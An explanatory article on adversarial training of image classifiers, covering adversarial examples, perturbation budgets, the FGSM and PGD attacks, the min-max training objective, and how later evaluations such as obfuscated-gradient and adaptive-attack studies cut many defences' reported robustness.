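# Adversarial training of image classifiers and its variants

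## Adversarial examples and what a defence must do

Adversarial training makes image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering. During training, a program alters images slightly to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. The method addresses a weakness of neural networks that came to light in 2013. An attacker can change a photograph so little that a person notices nothing, and the network will label it as something else entirely. Researchers have since tried many other remedies, but nearly all the defences that have held up under strong testing are versions of adversarial training.

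### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. A computer normally stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score z for each of k classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

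pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's label.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. For an image whose correct label is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches of images many thousands of times.

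Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. This gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. An attacker can make the network fail by changing the image in the direction that increases the loss.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way. They took an image x and a wrong label they chose, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the network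 gave the chosen label. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues attacked two small networks with changes that averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in the same networks. So the networks tolerated small changes in general but failed on particular ones that random sampling almost never finds. Some of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Across six models, the share of images that transferred to a second model in this way ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

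Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the same problem from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had long adapted their work to get past filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, describes an attack that lowered a classifier's score for the "malicious" class in small steps along the gradient. If a step took the sample more than a fixed distance from the original, the attack moved it back to that limit. The attack altered a handwritten 3 until a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, read it as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. It also disguised malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file almost always got it past a linear support vector machine.

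In the PDF experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately. The attack succeeded far more often once they added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, so the networks had seemed robust only because the first attack was poorly suited to them.

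### Budgets, datasets and two kinds of accuracy

A defence needs a stated perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to label it a dog. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets two conditions for a perturbation δ of an image x with correct label y to succeed. The network's highest score on x + δ must belong to a class other than y, and δ must lie within the permitted set, which usually consists of all changes whose norm, a measure of size, is at most ε.

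Two norms dominate the field. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any one colour value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is about 3% of the full range, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 picture at once. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change one colour value by half the full range and leave the rest alone, or change every value in a 32 × 32 picture by about 2.3/255. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable, since a perturbation that changes every value in such a picture by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

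Most experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which are collections of labelled images. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created the two CIFAR datasets, which contain very small colour pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes, including aeroplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Its small size reduces the computation needed for training, which matters because adversarial training requires so much. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The budgets in the table are those that Croce and colleagues set for their leaderboard.

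| Dataset | Images | Classes | Typical size in pixels | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) | 10 | 32 × 32 | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 32 × 32 | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | about 1 million | 1,000 | about 469 × 387 on average | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Since the attacker may also leave an image unaltered, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The gap is often wide. In a 2021 ranking that Croce and colleagues print, the leading CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.23% of images correctly when they were clean and 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the common test.

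Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would require determining, for every test image, whether any permitted change causes a misclassification. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause errors that the first one missed. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack and the budget.

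*RobustBench* uses the usual budgets, which earlier researchers chose so that no permitted change would alter an image's true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors can almost perfectly identify the images AutoAttack produces at that budget, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. The detection argument is weaker than it seems, because AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors. Another objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay within a norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede this, and agree that robustness within a small norm does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks. They still defend norm budgets, because a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly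 fail against realistic attacks too, and because the precise definition makes claims testable.

### Why many small changes add up

How can a change of 3% per colour value overturn a label? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that starts from the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the list of weights and η for the attacker's change. The score then shifts by the sum of the products of each weight with the change to its input. If no single change may exceed ε, the attacker does best to change every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

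η = ε · sign(w)

Each product of a weight and its input change now moves the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. The budget ε does not depend on image size, but the shift grows in proportion to n, so thousands of individually negligible changes add up to a large change in the output.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise is harmless. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the products mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift is εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 55 times smaller than the shift the attacker gets by matching the signs.

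Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in a largely linear way, because their designers choose components that are easy to train and such components tend to be close to linear. On this view an attacker can treat the loss as a straight slope around the image and use its gradient in place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

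x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ the network's weights, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack needs only one run of backpropagation, which is far less computation than the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. For a linear classifier choosing between two classes, FGSM is the most damaging attack within an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A neural network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after changes of that size.

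The success of FGSM does not prove the linear explanation behind it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along straight lines leading away from an image. If the linear explanation were right, the original and the FGSM image would normally share a region. They did not, and the line towards the FGSM image crossed more region boundaries than lines in random directions did. The idea that many small pixel changes add up to a large effect still explains adversarial examples for linear classifiers, and probably a good part of what happens in deep networks. But the gradient of a deep network's loss changes between the original image and the adversarial example, so the gradient at the original is only a rough guide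 to the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of adversarial training, therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each.

### The attacker a defence must withstand

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's answers. Researchers judge defences almost entirely against white-box attackers, although most real attackers are probably closer to black-box.

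Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even when its design is public, because designs leak. They allow a defender to keep secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke seven published defences, holds that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

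Hiding the weights also protects a model less than one might expect. Biggio and colleagues limited their attacker's access to the PDF detector to its answers on 100 sample files. The attacker trained a substitute on those answers, and files made to fool the substitute got past the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand weaker ones, but a defence that has only withstood a black-box attacker may fail once the weights are known. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box access gives the most accurate measurement because it permits the strongest attacks, and that it became the usual setting because researchers publish their code and trained networks.

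A defence must produce the correct label for every image within the budget, even when the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack especially for it (an adaptive attack). Ordinary testing cannot establish this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Slowing the search does not help much, because a classifier is just as vulnerable if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

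*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences into three groups. Some use a separate classifier to detect and reject attacked images. Others clean each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. The rest train the network itself on attacked images so that it labels them correctly. Detectors and cleaning steps are extra components, which a white-box attacker can take into account when designing the attack. Adversarial training in its basic form changes only the network's weights and adds no component at prediction time. An attacker can compute gradients through the trained network as easily as through any other, so claims about its robustness are comparatively easy to check.

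## The basic procedure: attack each batch, then train on it

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained networks on adversarial examples made with FGSM, but these networks still failed against attacks that took several smaller steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote the aim of a defence as a single optimisation problem and used PGD, a multi-step attack, to make the training images. Most later defences keep this procedure and change one part of it.

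### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that give a low average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss (cross-entropy in their experiments), S is the set of changes δ that the budget permits, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most for this network and image. The minimum outside is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

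Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses a change after the defender has fixed the weights. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses this order because it means the objective describes a white-box attacker who can fit the attack to the finished network. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.

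A network with a value close to zero on this objective would be safe from every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, because the maximum covers all permitted changes. In practice, training has to use whatever change an attack such as FGSM or PGD finds, and a low loss on those changes does not give the same guarantee.

### The procedure, step by step

For one batch of training images under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD adversarial training works as follows.

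1. Hold the network's weights fixed, and add a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value of every image.
2. Run the altered images through the network, compute the loss on their correct labels, and use backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each image.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
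4. If a colour value is now more than ε from its original, return it to the nearest permitted value. Keep it between 0 and 1 as well. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken its full number of steps.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with their correct labels, and update the weights to lower it.
7. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, using the updated weights.

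In symbols, with Π for the projection, each attack step is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used them in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, as did Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, but both groups used the TRADES loss instead of plain cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of the same size.

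In the earlier example, the attacker can set a red value of 120 anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient becomes negative because the other 3,071 values have also moved, the red value falls. Ten steps of 2 allow 20 units of movement in a range 16 units wide, so the attack can cross the whole range and still have steps left to change direction.

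Besides adding variety, the random start keeps the attack from always beginning at the unaltered image, where the first gradient can be useless. According to the tutorial, a network trained without random starts can learn a loss surface that is nearly flat exactly at the training images and steep a short distance away.

An ordinary training program needs only a small change to compute the perturbation and add it to each image before the usual training step. The tutorial demonstrates this on MNIST with a small convolutional network, a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a 20-step attack. The network mislabelled about 71% of attacked test digits after ordinary training and 2.8% after adversarial training. Doubling the number of attack steps or adding a random start barely changed the result. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, but the tutorial attributes this to the peculiarities of MNIST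 and describes it as unlikely on other datasets.

### The cost of each update

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. With K attack steps, one update therefore takes K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes, while ordinary training takes one of each. An update takes eight of each with the 7-step attack and eleven of each with the 10-step attack.

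Counting passes slightly overstates the computation required. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, so an efficient program can skip part of the backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training update with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as one without. Extra processors cannot run the steps in parallel, because each step starts from the image that the previous step produced.

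The attack adds computation only during training, and Mądry and colleagues limited this by running it from one random start per image in each pass over the dataset. They saw no benefit in using several starts per batch, because each image gets a new start on the next pass.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, unlike a deep network, the signs of the weights give the worst permitted change exactly. Consider a classifier with three inputs and weights w = (3, −2, 1), which predicts +1 if its score is positive and −1 otherwise. The image x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) has the true label +1. Its score is

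3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.2

and the prediction is correct. The worst ℓ∞ change moves the first and third inputs down by ε and the second up by ε. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. At ε = 0.1 the attacked image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) and its score is 0.6, still correct. At ε = 0.25 the image becomes (0.25, 0.65, 0.25), the score drops to −0.3, and the classifier is wrong. The label flips at ε = 0.2, where 6ε equals the original score.

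We then train the classifier for one step with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score of an image whose label is +1. This loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy. A gradient step of size 1 adds the image, multiplied by 1/(1 + eˢ), to the weights. The multiplier is larger for the image attacked at ε = 0.25 (0.57) than for the original image (0.23) because the loss is steeper where the classifier is wrong.

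| | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Score of original image | Worst score at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, −2, 1) | 6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| After a step on the original image | (3.12, −1.91, 1.12) | 6.14 | 1.35 | −0.18 |
| After a step on the attacked image | (3.14, −1.63, 1.14) | 5.91 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training raised the score, but it also raised the sum of the absolute weights, which let the attack lower the score by a larger amount. The training step on the attacked image raised the score and lowered the sum, so the classifier now narrowly withstands the attack.

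The reason is that the attacked image equals x − ε · sign(w). Adding it to the weights has the same effect as adding x, but also pulls every weight towards zero by an amount proportional to ε. A weight stays away from zero only if its input supports the correct label by more than ε on average. For example, if an input is 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can reverse it completely. The pull towards zero is then twice as strong as the push away, so the weight shrinks until the input no longer affects the output. An input that is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other keeps its weight, because the attacker can remove only a fifth of its value.

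Robustness depends on the ratio of the score to the sum of the absolute weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not improve this ratio, since the score would shrink equally. Training on worst cases improves it by moving weight away from inputs that small changes can overturn. The pull on the weights also fades once an image's score is well above zero even under attack, because the multiplier 1/(1 + eˢ) approaches zero, whereas a conventional penalty on the size of the weights would keep shrinking them.

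### Why the gradient at the attacked image trains the network

The worst change δ depends on the weights, so a different network would face a different attack. It is not obvious that a training program may ignore this, treat the attacked image as an ordinary fixed image and compute the usual gradient. A result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, gives the justification. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image. If a single change δ* causes that loss, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then

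∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights could affect φ by changing the loss at δ* and by slightly shifting the worst attack. The shift has no first-order effect because δ* already maximizes the loss, and moving to a nearby attack gives no first-order increase. To first order, then, only the change in the loss at δ* matters. In a linear classifier, the worst attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so a small update normally leaves it unchanged. For deep networks, the theorem saves a lot of computation because the program doesn't have to backpropagate through the attack's steps.

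Real training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Most networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has no derivative at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since training almost never lands exactly on a point without a derivative. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum, a change that causes a higher loss than similar changes but a lower loss than some very different one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply in that case, but that training works well in practice.

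Suppose PGD finds a change that causes a loss of 2 but misses another permitted change that causes a loss of 3. The gradient at the first change shows how to lower the loss of 2 but not the loss of 3, which may stay the same or rise. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a worse case, in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is exactly zero, so training stops even though the true worst-case loss could still fall. Similarly, when the attack is too weak to fool the network, the loss and gradient on its images are close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing from them even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

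Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so training on it makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. If the point really fools the network, the update lowers the loss there. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem. In practice, according to the tutorial, the better the attack solves the inner problem, the more closely training behaves as if the theorem held.

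Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that a training step lowers the worst-case loss φ. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that moving the weights against the gradient at any worst-case change lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which several changes tie for worst. For example, a network with two weights might have two tied attacks, A and B, whose gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A small step of size t against A's gradient changes the weights by (−t, −t). The loss under A falls by 2t, but the loss under B rises by t, and since φ is the higher of the two, φ rises. This happens at any learning rate. The original proof had shown only that moving along the gradient raises φ, and with tied attacks it does not follow that moving the opposite way lowers it.

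Latorre and colleagues' remedy combines the gradients of several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the idea to language models, describes the method as a search for the best weighted average. In the example above, two thirds of A's gradient plus one third of B's gives (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the remedy increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But plain PGD training still did better on networks with the standard combination of ReLU and batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values inside the network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. PGD training is therefore justified mostly by experiment, though Danskin's theorem suggests why it might work.

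### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD often stops at poor local maxima, which would make the final loss vary widely between random starts. They took five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss levelled off, on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

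The PGD runs ended at different maxima of the loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So an image has many separate adversarial examples, all about equally damaging, and PGD easily finds one of them.

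From this result, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients, and that a network trained to resist it will also resist other such attacks. They acknowledged that all 100,000 runs could have missed an isolated, much higher maximum. The result also bears on Latorre and colleagues' objection, because many distinct attacks with almost the same loss are close to the tied case that breaks the corollary. Such near-ties are probably common in practice. But the gradients for these attacks must mostly change the weights in similar ways, because the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

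Their own MNIST network later showed a limit of the conjecture. They had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks, and PGD under an ℓ2 budget rarely fooled it, even with perturbations of size 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues counted this as robustness. In a later revision, they reported that an attack using only the network's decisions, not its gradients, found far more adversarial examples. The network had probably learnt filters that hide the gradient from PGD, so testing with PGD had greatly overestimated its ℓ2 robustness.

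### Why robust networks need to be larger

A network classifies its training images correctly if its decision boundary puts each image on the right side. Robust classification also requires the boundary to stay outside the box of permitted changes around every image. A straight line may separate the images but still cut through many of these boxes, in which case the network needs a more complicated boundary.

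Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by starting with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, then repeatedly doubling its size. The small networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks avoided this failure, and their loss on attacked images fell as they grew.

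"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. After PGD training, the average loss on attacked training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 33% and 98% for the correct class. With the wider network, clean test accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

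These numbers support only part of the argument for size. The wide network could fit the attacked training images almost perfectly, which the narrow one could not, so size did remove an obstacle to training. But it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. The main remaining problem was to make the robustness carry over to new images.

### The published accuracies

Mądry and colleagues trained their main MNIST network with a 40-step attack at ε = 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 network, the wide ResNet, with the 7-step attack at ε = 8/255. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly.

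| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Strongest attack made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same wide ResNet had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, but only 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Training it on FGSM images gave 0.0% under PGD. PGD training therefore greatly improved accuracy under attack, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The black-box attack in the last row of the table was noticeably less effective.

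The strong MNIST result owes much to how simple the images are. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters multiplied a pixel by a constant, subtracted a threshold and set negative results to zero. A dark pixel more than ε below the threshold therefore still gives zero after any allowed perturbation. Since MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, this removes most of the perturbation and keeps the digit. The filters were closely fitted to the perturbation limit used in training, and accuracy dropped sharply once ε went slightly above 0.3. The filters were also not enough by themselves, since a simple PGD attack fooled a network on every test image when Mądry and colleagues built the same features into it by hand, without adversarial training.

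CIFAR-10 photographs have no such clean division between light and dark, so the task is harder, as the accuracy of 45.8% reflects. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but far from satisfactory. They published both networks and invited others to attack them. By the paper's 2018 conference version, they had received about fifteen entries for MNIST, the best of which, among black-box attacks, lowered accuracy to about 93%. No CIFAR-10 entry had lowered accuracy below the 64% reached by their own black-box attack.

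The white-box figure has also held up. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below the published 45.8%. The conjecture that no gradient attack would do much better than PGD was therefore close to right for this network, although the 20-step attack missed some adversarial examples.

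## How robustness is measured, and why early claims shrank

Unlike Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, many defences from the same years lost most of their reported robustness, and some lost all of it, when other researchers attacked them more carefully. The original tests had missed many adversarial examples.

### A figure that can only fall

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so new attacks on the same network, budget and test images can lower it but never raise it. Once an attack finds a permitted change to an image that fools the network, that image counts as an error even if later attacks fail on it.

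Suppose a network labels 100 images correctly, attack A fools it on 30 of them, and attack B fools it on 30, 10 of which are the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they fool the network on 50 images, so the true figure is at most 50%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner recommend counting this way, scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

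Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no permitted change alters the label. According to Croce and colleagues, this bound is often far too low, especially if the network was not trained with certification in mind. But it can come close to the upper bound from attacks. RobustBench lists a small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true value lies between the two. That network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

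### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. Gradient masking makes this gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack fails and the network looks robust. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable, and described three ways it happens.

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the colour either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so the derivative is zero or does not exist. An attacker can run the encoding normally to get the network's output, then substitute a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. If a defence cleans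 the image and returns something close to the original, the attacker can often ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient.

A defence can make gradients random by, for example, resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker averages the gradient over many draws to look for a change to the image that works on average.

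Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of all these stages, so if each of 50 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid this by rewriting the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

A defense may be masking gradients if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The same is true if a larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often, or if the attack ever fails with an unlimited budget, which lets the attacker replace the picture entirely.

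### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attacks, but offered no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative model and still labelled 55% of the attacked digits correctly.

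The table gives some of the results at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The second column describes what happens to an image before classification.

| Defence | Treatment of the image | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Turns each colour value into ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image towards one that a generative model finds more probable | 46% | 9% |
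| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the size and adds a border, both at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | None | 45.8% | 47% |

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding used an attack built specially for it, which left accuracy at 80%. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, which should have raised suspicion, since a white-box attack ought to be more effective than a transferred one. An attack using the smooth substitute lowered it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. The network was trained on images from the original, weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust either.

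The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, PGD and cascade, were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published claims for either, but the claims for cascade training were much weaker to begin with. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

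Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defences, taken from three leading conferences, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but they reported results for every defence they selected. The designers of twelve confirmed the findings, and the remaining group did not reply.

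The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Some designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had combined so many aims in one loss that the attack achieved none of them well. In a few cases, the attack could raise the loss without bringing the network closer to an error.

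One defence looked sound enough that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attacks. It trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images, and in one version it assigned each image to the class whose detector scored highest. The designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do that without changing the label, by raising all ten scores equally. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. This reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 37%, which is lower than PGD adversarial training achieves.

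Several designers had claimed that combining their defense with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone. Many of these combinations turned out to be less robust than adversarial training by itself because, as with thermometer encoding, the added component weakened the attack used to generate the training images.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They argue that one can build a defence that blocks any given fixed attack without being robust. They recommend looking for the weakest part of each new defence and designing the attack around it.

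### AutoAttack

Designing an attack by hand takes skill and time, and readers cannot easily tell whether the designer tried hard enough. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard minimum test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and corrected both.

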